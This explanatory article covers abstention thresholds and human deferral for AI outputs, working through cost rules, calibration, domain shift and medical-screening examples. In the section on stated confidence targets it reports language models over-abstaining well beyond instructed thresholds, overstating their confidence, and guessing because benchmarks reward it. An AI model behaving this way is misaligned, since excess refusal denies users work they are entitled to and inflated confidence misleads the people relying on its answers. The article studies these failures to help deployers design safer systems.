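# Setting abstention thresholds when a model's confidence shifts across domains

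## What an abstention threshold does

An abstention threshold is the minimum confidence score at which an organisation uses a model's output as it stands. Below that score, the model gives no answer and, in most workplaces, a person decides. C. K. Chow analysed the idea in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and researchers have since called it the reject option, selective prediction or selective classification. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gives the example of a lender whose model decides the clear loan applications and passes borderline ones to an analyst. The threshold is hard to choose because the same score can correspond to different error rates in different kinds of task, and because those rates change when patients, documents, customers or equipment change.

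### From a photograph to a dermatologist's desk

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (2023) describes how a patient with a worrying mole was assessed in Birmingham in 2022. The family doctor referred the patient to an imaging hub, where an assistant photographed the mole with a smartphone through a magnifying lens. DERM, a program from the company Skin Analytics, analysed the picture and compared the result with fixed thresholds. If the mole crossed the threshold for melanoma, DERM labelled it melanoma, even when a harmless growth was more likely. The pictures then went to a hospital dermatologist, who chose between discharge, biopsy and follow-up. If all the patient's moles came out benign, the patient was eligible for discharge.

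The developers had set the thresholds to catch at least 95% of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas, and 90% of some less dangerous conditions. In those years a second dermatologist checked every proposed discharge, and in Birmingham more than a third were overturned. That check is no longer universal. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that DERM had gone live across 18 hospital trusts and was discharging patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist's review.

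A *confidence score* is a number that a model, or an estimator added to it, gives an output to reflect how likely it is to be correct. (DERM's thresholds apply to suspicion of disease, so low suspicion of every disease amounts to high confidence in "benign".) The *threshold* is the lowest score at which the organisation uses the output without a person deciding the case, and cases that reach it are *accepted cases*. *Abstention* means that the model gives no answer on a case, and *deferral* means that the case then goes to a person to decide. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" abstains without deferring. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, also counts refusals of harmful or unanswerable requests as abstention, but a confidence threshold governs only the cases where the model is too unsure of its answer.

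### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe what a threshold does. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the model decides alone, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. Ten invented cases, sorted by score, are enough to compute both.

| Case | Score | Model's output | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | correct | accept | accept |
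| 2 | 0.97 | correct | accept | accept |
| 3 | 0.94 | correct | accept | accept |
| 4 | 0.92 | correct | accept | accept |
| 5 | 0.88 | wrong | defer | accept |
| 6 | 0.85 | correct | defer | accept |
| 7 | 0.81 | correct | defer | accept |
| 8 | 0.74 | wrong | defer | defer |
| 9 | 0.66 | correct | defer | defer |
| 10 | 0.58 | wrong | defer | defer |

At a threshold of 0.90, the model decides four of the ten cases and gets all four right, so coverage is 40% and selective risk is 0%. At 0.80, it decides seven and gets one wrong, so coverage rises to 70% and selective risk to about 14%. With no threshold, the error rate is 30%. The 0.90 threshold sends six cases to a person, including three that the model had right.

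*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives general definitions of coverage and selective risk. Let g(x) equal 1 when the score of case x reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and let ℓ equal 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a correct one. Coverage is φ = E[g(x)], and selective risk is R = E[ℓ · g(x)] / φ, where E denotes the average over all cases.

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*. In the table, risk stays at zero up to 40% coverage, jumps to 20% at 50%, falls to 14% at 70% and ends at 30%. So a stricter threshold does not always mean a lower error rate among accepted cases, especially in a small sample. Curves from larger sets are smoother. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested a 2017 image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of small photographs, and measured an error rate of 4.9%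 at 96% coverage, 1.5% at 85% and 0.9% at 79%. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways for a deployer to use such a curve, which are to cap the risk and take the most coverage available, or to fix the coverage and take the lowest risk.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real curves with the best possible curve, which comes from a score that ranks every correct output above every wrong one. For the ten cases, such a score would rank the seven correct outputs first, so coverage could reach 70% with no errors. The actual score gives one error at that coverage because case 5, which is wrong, ranks above three correct outputs.

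### Calibration and discrimination

That misplaced case is a failure of *discrimination*, which is how well scores rank correct outputs above incorrect ones, regardless of their numerical values. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table has 21 pairs of one correct and one incorrect output, and the score ranks 17 of them in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.81.

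*Calibration* is agreement between scores and outcomes. When scores are calibrated, about 90% of the cases scored 0.9 are correct. The ten scores are overconfident because they average 0.83 while only 70% of the outputs are correct. Even perfectly calibrated scores can fail to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. If a model gave all ten cases a score of 0.70, it would be perfectly calibrated on them, but any threshold would accept all of them or none.

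Squaring every score leaves the model's answers unchanged. The scores become 0.98, 0.94, 0.88, 0.85, 0.77, 0.72, 0.66, 0.55, 0.44 and 0.34. Their order is the same, so the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve don't change. The average is now 0.71, far closer to the true accuracy of 70%. But a threshold left at 0.80 accepts four cases instead of seven, and the number sent to reviewers doubles from three to six. To keep accepting the original seven, someone has to lower the threshold to 0.64. Taking square roots of the original scores also leaves the answers unchanged, but it has the opposite effect on the number accepted. Nine cases clear 0.80, two of them wrong, and selective risk rises from 14% to 22%.

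Rabanser and Papernot show that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves the accepted cases at a given coverage unchanged. This protects a deployer who accepts the top 70% of a batch, but not one who uses a fixed threshold of 0.80. It also means that correcting the scores does little to improve a poor ranking. In their image-classification experiments, temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a classifier's raw outputs by one constant, improved calibration but left the distance to the ideal curve largely unchanged. Temperature scaling can reorder a few cases when there are several classes, but the effect is small. Averaging five separately trained networks reordered the cases and narrowed the distance most.

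Discrimination matters more than calibration for setting a threshold. A deployer with enough labelled cases can measure the error rate at each cut-off of a badly calibrated score, but no cut-off will separate right answers from wrong ones well if the score ranks them badly. Calibration matters most when the threshold comes from a formula that treats the score as a probability, such as Chow's rule, which weighs the chance of an error against the penalty for abstaining.

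A new version of DERM in April 2022 kept the old sensitivity targets, but the share of Birmingham patients eligible for discharge rose from 26.8% to 41.2%. Part of that rise may reflect a different set of patients rather than the new model. When pre-cancerous lesions are counted along with cancers, the share of lesions needing referral that DERM did refer fell from 93.4% to 87.4%.

### Release, defer, flag

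Screening programmes often put two thresholds on a scale of suspicion. The system *releases* cases below the lower threshold as normal, *defers* those between the two, and *flags* those above the upper one as probably abnormal. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues proposed such a scheme, called "decision referral", in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues later studied a version of it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), using the examinations of 461,818 women at 12 German sites between 2021 and 2023.

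The software scored each examination from 0 to 1. Its thresholds were set on separate, older German data to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and flag 1.5%. In use, it tagged 56.7% as normal and flagged 1.5%, leaving roughly 42% with no tag. Two differently tuned models produced the two tags, so describing them as two cuts on one scale is a simplification. Radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged normal. They found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations tagged normal, or 1.7 per 10,000. This is a lower bound on the cancers that would have been missed if those examinations had been released unread, because it excludes any that the radiologists also missed.

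A flag saves nobody any work, even though it is a confident output. In the German scheme, the alert appeared after a radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious, and the radiologist then had to look again at the marked region and accept or reject the suggestion. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The median reading time was 16 seconds for an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds for an untagged one and 99 seconds for a flagged one. Coverage should therefore include only the released cases. A deployer who also counts the flagged ones because the model was confident about them will budget for too few staff.

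### Where the scores come from

An ordinary classifier produces a score as a by-product. Its last layer gives each class a positive number, the numbers sum to one, and the largest serves as the score. Geifman and El-Yaniv pointed out that this score can be useful without being a true probability, as long as it ranks cases sensibly.

A language model's confidence can be measured in several ways. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tests 27 methods on medical consultations: ten use the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer, thirteen use agreement among repeated answers, and four use the model's own statement of confidence. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) describes typical ways to get the last two measures. For stated confidence, the user asks the model for a number from 0 to 100. For agreement, the user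 samples perhaps 20 answers to the same question and takes the fraction that match. Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be correct.

These scores are not interchangeable. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared them on five small open Qwen2.5 models. When asked for a number, the models stated 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. On 842 questions with all the signals available, stated confidence (taken as verbal labels and corrected) had about half the calibration error of agreement among ten answers, 0.037 against 0.070. Stated confidence looked calibrated because it stayed near the average success rate, much like the model that scores everything 0.70. Agreement separated right from wrong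 answers about twice as well, but it required generating ten answers instead of one. Probes came in between, though in half of the 24 model-and-task combinations, a classifier that used only the question's wording did at least as well as the probe at the earliest informative layer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a similar split in models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, where stated confidence was near the maximum whether the answer was right or wrong, while probes had an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same questions.

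Agreement among a model's answers can also mislead, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) sampled 50 answers per question on a set of graduate-level science problems. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model since surpassed by newer ones, reached 80% agreement on 77% of the cases and was wrong on 48% of those. Its error rate over all cases was 52%, so a threshold of 0.80 would have deferred almost a quarter of the cases and lowered the error rate by only four percentage points. The same threshold would have helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason step by step. That model reached 80% agreement on 59% of cases and was wrong on 28% of them, compared with 42% overall, a reduction of 14 points. Ding's exploratory check on three newer Claude models also found high agreement on wrong answers.

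### When the cases change

Deployers compute a threshold from a *calibration set*, which is a group of labelled cases not used in training, and apply it to new, unlabelled cases. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the two groups, and it comes in three kinds. The inputs can change, as when staff in the DERM deployment photographed a few moles with an unapproved type of lens. The prevalence can also change. NICE, which issues guidance to the English health service, puts confirmed skin cancer at 6% of urgent skin referrals, and that share would fall if family doctors referred more freely. Finally, the link between input and outcome can change, as when borrowers with the same income and history repay less often after a recession. Rabanser warns that under any of these shifts, a system may abstain too often or accept cases it should have deferred.

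The same problem arises across *domains*, meaning the kinds of task, site, population or document within which a score behaves consistently. Sometimes a deployer knows too little about a domain to trust any cut-off. The 2021–22 DERM deployment had final diagnoses for only 94 lesions on the two darkest of six skin types. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes an option, meant to satisfy NICE's guidance, that sends patients with these skin types to a clinician even when DERM would discharge them. The option applies regardless of the score and affects about 2–4% of patients.

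Even within one domain, the right threshold depends on how the model is used. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* lists a 2023 study that simulated three uses of one mammography product. To take about half of the examinations off the radiologists' list, the researchers released those scoring 3 or less. With the software as a second reader, they sent scores of 8.74 and above to a consensus meeting, which led to as many meetings as two human readers had. When the software worked alone, they counted scores of 7.57 and above as abnormal. Another study in the review took its cut-off from an outside development set, and a third displayed the vendor's default bands and set no cut-off.

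## Deriving the threshold from costs

A deployer can calculate a threshold from the cost of a wrong output, the cost of a review and the reviewer's error rate. The basic rule is from Chow, who worked out in a 1970 paper when a character-reading machine should reject a character instead of guessing.

### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that the model's output is correct. A wrong output costs E, an abstention costs r, and a correct output costs nothing. Using the output then costs (1 − p)E on average, while abstaining costs r whatever the case. Using the output is cheaper when (1 − p)E < r, which rearranges to

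p > 1 − r/E.

If an error costs 100 and an abstention costs 4, the threshold is 0.96. This threshold minimizes expected cost because it selects the action with the lower expected cost in every case. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so their unit doesn't matter.

At a threshold of 0.96, the riskiest accepted cases have a 4% chance of being wrong, and the accepted cases as a group have a lower error rate. Chow expressed this as a slope. At the best threshold, rejecting another 100 cases would remove about four errors, which is just enough to offset the rejections.

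### Adding the reviewer's mistakes

The person who decides a deferred case takes time and is sometimes wrong. Suppose the reviewer errs with probability h and those errors cost as much as the model's. A deferral then costs r + hE, and the model should decide when (1 − p)E < r + hE, or

p > 1 − h − r/E.

With an error cost of 100, a review cost of 4 and h = 0.02, the threshold is 1 − 0.02 − 0.04 = 0.94. At that score, both choices cost 6. A case at 0.80 costs 20 if the model decides it and 6 if a person does, so it should go to the person. A case at 0.97 costs 3 with the model and still 6 with the person.

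The optimal threshold never exceeds 1 − h, even if reviews are free. Reviewers get 98% of cases right, so a manager who sets the threshold at 0.99 to be safe would send them some cases that the model gets right more often than they do. The organisation would pay for those reviews and end up with more errors.

The table repeats the calculation for three kinds of mistake. All the costs and error rates in it are illustrative.

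| Mistake | Error cost | Review cost | Reviewer error (h) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer on a mammogram | $50,000 | $40 | 0.0002 | 0.999 |
| Privileged document handed to the other side | $5,000 | $10 | 0.008 | 0.99 |
| Genuine payment blocked as fraud | $40 | $4 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

In the cancer row, h is easy to confuse with the radiologist's miss rate. The row assumes the radiologist misses one cancer in five. Near the threshold, only one examination in 1,000 contains a cancer, so the radiologist wrongly clears one examination in 5,000, which gives h = 0.0002. Entering the miss rate of 0.2 as h would give a threshold of about 0.80, and the software would release examinations with a one-in-five chance of cancer.

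For the privileged document (a confidential exchange between lawyer and client, which a party may withhold in a lawsuit), the lawyer's own mistakes affect the threshold more than the lawyer's fee does. Halving the fee would move the threshold only from 0.99 to 0.991. The payment row covers only the output "block". Letting a fraudulent payment through may cost hundreds of dollars, so that output needs its own, higher threshold.

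### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose 300 of each day's 1,000 cases score below 0.94, but the reviewers have time for only 200. If all errors cost the same, the reviewers should take the 200 lowest-scoring cases. If those are the cases below 0.90, the threshold becomes 0.90.

A review cost of 8 instead of 4 would have given the same result, since 1 − 0.02 − 0.08 = 0.90. Limited capacity therefore acts as a surcharge s on each review:

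p > 1 − h − (r + s)/E,

where the deployer raises s until the deferrals fit the time available. Economists call s a shadow price, and it has a practical meaning. At a score of 0.90 the model's decision costs 10 on average and a review costs 6, so one more review slot would save 4. The organisation should add reviewers as long as the extra slots cost less than that on top of the normal review cost.

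When one team serves several queues, the surcharge s is the same for all of them but lowers their thresholds by different amounts. A surcharge of 4 lowers the threshold by 0.04 where an error costs 100, but by only 0.004 where an error costs 1,000. Reviewers should start with the cases where a review saves the most money, (1 − p − h)E − r. If they worked through a shared list in order of score, they would spend time on doubtful cases where an error costs little.

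### Four premises and their problems

The argument depends on four assumptions, each open to challenge: the score is a calibrated probability, someone can state the costs, h is known, and cases are independent.

Raw scores are often badly calibrated. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, asked ten language models for their confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. GPT-4.1 mini's confidence averaged 0.91, with a calibration error of 0.84. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests that reported confidence may reflect the decision to answer more than the quality of the answer. For Google's Gemma 3 on short factual questions, that decision accounted for about 35% of the variation in one confidence measure, and correctness for 0.2%.

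The rule depends on p, and the score is only a means of estimating it. A deployer with enough labelled cases can therefore put the cut-off where measured accuracy reaches 94%, whatever the raw score is at that point. This works when scores vary and the labelled cases resemble the new ones. It fails when nearly every score is the same, as on one benchmark where Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 in 292 of 296 valid responses. It also fails when a correction measured in one domain does not hold in another.

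Any threshold implies a price for an error, even for a missed cancer, which many people would refuse to price. With a review cost of 4 and h = 0.02, choosing 0.90 implies an error cost of 50. Rough figures are often good enough. Doubling the error cost from 100 to 200 raises the threshold from 0.94 to 0.96, and halving it from 100 to 50 lowers the threshold to 0.90. If many cases score between 0.90 and 0.96, though, even these small changes greatly affect the reviewers' workload. It is harder to set a threshold when errors in the same queue differ greatly in cost, as with a fraudulent payment of $20 and one of $20,000. In that case, the deployer should let E, and so the threshold, vary with the size of the payment.

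The reviewer's error rate, h, is probably the least reliable of the four. Organisations that measure it at all usually do so on an ordinary mix of cases, but the deferred cases are harder. If reviewers are wrong on 10% of those instead of 2%, the threshold should be 0.86 instead of 0.94, and every case between the two goes to a person even though accepting the model's answer would have a lower expected cost. Deployers can get a better estimate by measuring h on cases near the threshold, with a second person judging a sample without seeing the first decision. Even then, h may rise with workload. If reviewers make a different kind of mistake from the model's, with a different cost, the deployer should replace hE with the expected cost of the reviewers' mistakes.

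When errors share a cause, their expected number stays the same but the spread changes. If a model decides 1,000 cases with a 97% chance of being right on each, the expected number of errors is 30 whether or not they are independent. Independent errors would nearly always number between 15 and 45, whereas one faulty document template could cause no errors on most days and hundreds on a bad one. The rule then understates the harm if hundreds of simultaneous errors do more than proportionate damage, for instance by bringing in a regulator. A deployer can raise E for batches with a common source, or defer a few cases from each batch regardless of score. Chow's rule leaves out the value of the second option because it ignores what a review of one case reveals about the rest.

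### Explicit confidence targets

A language model could in principle apply the rule itself if its instructions stated the threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating it in benchmark instructions. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined marked answers only as right or wrong. On such a test, "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake, so a guess can only help. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, makes the case again and attributes part of the hallucination problem to evaluations that reward unwarranted guessing.

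Their suggested instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

The denominator is positive, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when p is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake). A model that is 80% likely to be right then gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

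This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a mistake loses 1 + t/(1 − t) points, which equals 1/(1 − t). The ratio r/E is therefore 1 − t, so the threshold is t. A deployer who wants a threshold of 0.94 would announce a penalty of about 15.7 points per mistake.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but calls this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A benchmark can use an arbitrary threshold t as long as its instructions state it, but a hospital or bank has to derive t from the costs.

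### Whether models follow the target

Language models respond to a stated confidence threshold but follow it only loosely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions with four options. They first made the models answer every question and took a confidence score from the token probabilities, corrected using a separate 1,000 questions. They then told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps.

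GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer ones have surpassed, abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Its earlier confidence score predicted abstention about as strongly as the stated threshold did. But the model was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a stated threshold of only about 46%. According to the researchers' fitted formula, telling it to answer above 50% confidence had roughly the effect of an 82% threshold, and at a stated threshold of 90% it would usually abstain even when fully confident. This caution improved accuracy only slightly, by about 1.1 percentage points among the questions it answered for every 10-point increase in the threshold.

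The same researchers showed that confidence causally affects whether a model abstains. In Gemma 3 27B, they identified the pattern of internal activity that distinguished confident from unconfident answers. Adding this pattern while the model worked on new questions lowered the abstention rate from 28% to 7%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

However, wording mattered a great deal. With the instruction written for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They also dropped a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in an earlier round. The results therefore come from models and prompts selected for producing abstentions, and deployers who don't select this way should expect models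 to follow the stated threshold less closely.

Models do worse when they are told only the penalty and have to work out the threshold themselves. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a mistake up to 100 points, where the right threshold is 0.99. The ten models they tested still answered almost every question, and adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding any answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the score of all ten models. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The rule was sound, but the models' stated confidence was far too high, so all ten still scored below the zero they would have got by abstaining on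 every question.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried rewarding abstention instead. They gave GPT-5 mini 14,267 short factual questions and told it that a correct answer would score 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" g. If p is the probability of being correct, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > g, so the implied threshold is (1 + g)/2. Some prompts also listed five principles, including telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

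| Reward for "I don't know" | Implied threshold | Coverage, payoffs only | Wrong answers, payoffs only | Coverage, with principles | Wrong answers, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none announced | 0.50 | 85% | 49% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 69% | 42% | 59% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 42% | 56% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 68% | 42% | 59% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 65% | 40% | 61% | 38% |

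A model that accurately estimated its chance of being right and maximized its expected score would have given at most 10% wrong answers in the last row. GPT-5 mini gave about 40%. Offering some reward for abstaining made a clear difference, but the size of the reward hardly mattered, and the five principles had more effect than quadrupling it. The model was also insensitive to extreme rewards and penalties. With a penalty of 100 points, the share of wrong answers was still 42.5%. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, the best policy was never to answer, but the model still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

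Zong and colleagues also compared their full prompt with a plain cut-off on stated confidence, set to accept the same share of questions. The cut-off did slightly better for GPT-5 mini, with 32% wrong answers against the prompt's 36%. The prompt did better by about one percentage point on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by six on Llama 3 8B. Such a prompt can therefore help, but its payoffs are not a reliable way to set the error rate. For an off-the-shelf model, the threshold should be set outside the model, where the deployer can measure its effect.

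Training can make a model follow targets more closely. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure of an earlier attempt, which used the t/(1 − t) penalty with randomly chosen targets, to a routine step in the training algorithm. The model writes several responses to one question, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's spread. If the group contains only two kinds of outcome, such as mistakes and abstentions, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so targets of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same effect on training. The researchers removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, whose large penalties would otherwise have dominated training.

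The change partly worked. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still nine points short of the highest target. A larger version with 30 billion parameters missed its targets by only 0.1 percentage points on average when He and colleagues pooled all the questions from eight benchmarks. On separate benchmarks, however, the average shortfall was zero on school mathematics, 7 points on graduate-level science and 37 points on a set of obscure factual questions.

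## Why the same score means different things in different domains

Suppose an insurer's model gives thousands of its outputs a confidence score of 0.90. Half of them are accident dates found in claim files, and 98% of those are right. The other half are decisions about whether the policy covers the damage, and 82% of those are right. The score matches the combined accuracy of 90%, but it is too low for the dates and too high for the coverage decisions.

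*Pooled calibration* is agreement between scores and outcomes over all cases at once. *Calibration within a domain*, or domain-conditional calibration, requires that agreement in each domain separately. The pooled accuracy at a given score is a weighted average of the domains' accuracies, and the weights are the domains' shares of the cases with that score. If the mix moves to 20% task A and 80% task B, accuracy at 0.90 becomes

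0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.852.

The error rate has risen from 10% to 14.8%, although the model is the same and does each task as well as before.

Relying on the pooled figure costs money even when the mix doesn't change. At the earlier costs (100 for an error, 4 for a review, and a reviewer who errs 2% of the time), accepting an output scored 0.90 appears to cost 10 and deferring it 6, so an insurer that uses the pooled figure defers every such output. But accepting one from task A would cost only 2. With an even mix, accepting task A outputs and deferring task B outputs would lower the average cost from 6 to 4. If an error cost 40 instead of 100, the insurer would make the opposite mistake. Accepting would appear to cost 4 and deferring 4.8, so the insurer would accept all of them, including task B outputs that cost 7.2 each to accept.

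### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort cases into bins by score, measure the gap between the average score and the share of correct outputs in each bin, drop the sign, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − average score_b|,

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n the total. For the insurer's cases scored 0.90, the pooled ECE is zero because the two tasks' errors cancel inside the bin. Calculated for each task, it is 0.08 for both. That figure reveals the problem but not its direction. Someone who knows only that the ECE is 0.08 can't tell whether to lower the threshold, as task A requires, or raise it, as task B does. The remedy is to report the gap with its sign, for each domain and range of scores.

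ECE is also unreliable in small samples. If a bin holds six cases and their score of 0.90 is perfectly calibrated, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.11. Many researchers therefore prefer the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower values are better. The insurer's even mix has a Brier score of 0.090, and replacing 0.90 with 0.98 for task A and 0.82 for task B lowers it to 0.084. The improvement is small because most of the Brier score comes from errors that adjusting the scores cannot remove.

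### How much real domains differ

The gaps in tests of language models are often much wider than the insurer's. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RMCB, a benchmark of 347,496 worked answers from six open-weight models with 4 to 33 billion parameters. For one of the measures, each model solved a question and then picked one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The results for LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B vary widely between test sets.

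| Test set | Content | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | competition mathematics | 84% | 0.045 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | graduate-level questions in many subjects | 62% | 0.047 | 0.79 |
| BBH | general reasoning | 79% | 0.056 | 0.73 |
| LegalBench | legal reasoning | 70% | 0.132 | 0.69 |
| FinQA | calculations from financial reports | 34% | 0.400 | 0.58 |
| MedMCQA | medical exam questions | 26% | 0.415 | 0.54 |

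On FinQA, the ECE of 0.40 requires overconfidence, because accuracy was 0.34 and even a confidence of zero on every answer would have been only 0.34 too low. Recalibrating the stated confidence would not be enough, since its AUROC of 0.58 means it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. A deployer would need a different score or a person to check the answers.

Qwen3-14B, another of the six, had 94% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02 on MATH, but 36% accuracy and an ECE of 0.53 on FinQA. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 0.96 on MATH and 0.89 on FinQA, so it was about equally confident in both domains and looked calibrated on MATH, where it was usually right.

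The medical result is doubtful, so the 0.415 is weak evidence about medicine. All six models got between 23% and 29% of MedMCQA right, about what guessing among four options would achieve, and every scoring method had an AUROC near 0.5. But EXAONE got 67% on MedQA, another set of medical exam questions in the same benchmark. A fault in the MedMCQA answer key, or in how the researchers matched answers to it, could produce this pattern.

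Tasks in the same field can belong to different domains. EXAONE got 57% on TAT-QA and 34% on FinQA, though both involve financial tables and text. In law, it got 70% on LegalBench and 26% on a collection of law exams.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also trained separate estimators on 10,000 questions from ten other datasets, including one each in medicine, finance and law. A small text classifier that read the whole worked answer cut EXAONE's ECE from 0.132 to 0.031 on LegalBench and from 0.400 to 0.203 on FinQA, but did slightly worse than stated confidence on MATH. Its AUROC, averaged over models and test sets, was 0.672, the highest of any method. So labels from the same field can help a good deal, but an ECE of 0.2 on a new financial dataset is still far too large for a threshold of 0.94.

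*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests knowledge and abstention together, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one and an abstention scores zero, so a model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. The net score runs from −100 to 100. In the launch results (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025), all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best model varied by domain. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

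Newer models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions that had become too easy, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. Carbon's was 11%. If partly correct answers count as zero in the net score, Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so about 7% of its answers were wrong, excluding partly correct ones. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but missed the top three in net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

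A law firm could use these standings to choose a model but not to set a threshold. The headline figures pool six domains, and the chart by domain colours each model only relative to the others in that domain. The chart therefore shows which model is best at law, but not whether that model is more reliable in law than in health.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

With some labelled cases, a deployer can fit a formula that turns raw scores into better estimates of the probability of being correct. The two most common formulas work with the log-odds of the score,

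logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)),

which is 0 for a score of 0.50 and about 2.20 for 0.90. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a constant T and converts the result back into a probability:

corrected score = σ(logit(s) / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.50, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. For the insurer, T = 1.45 corrects a score of 0.90 to 0.82 for task B, and T = 0.56 corrects it to 0.98 for task A. A single temperature computed from an even mix of the two tasks at that score would be 1, which leaves the score at 0.90 for both.

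If one temperature calibrates all the scores within a task, the deployer can also convert a required probability into a raw-score threshold for that task. A required probability of 0.94 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.83 on task A and 0.98 on task B.

Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.50 to the other. If a model states 0.90 on financial questions and is right 36% of the time, the best temperature brings the score down only to just above 0.50. *Platt scaling* adds a shift b and replaces the division with a slope a:

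corrected score = σ(a · logit(s) + b).

A negative b can lower a score of 0.90 to 0.36. With a threshold of 0.94, the difference between the two corrections hardly matters because the case is deferred under either one. It does matter when the threshold is low or when reviewers take the most doubtful cases first.

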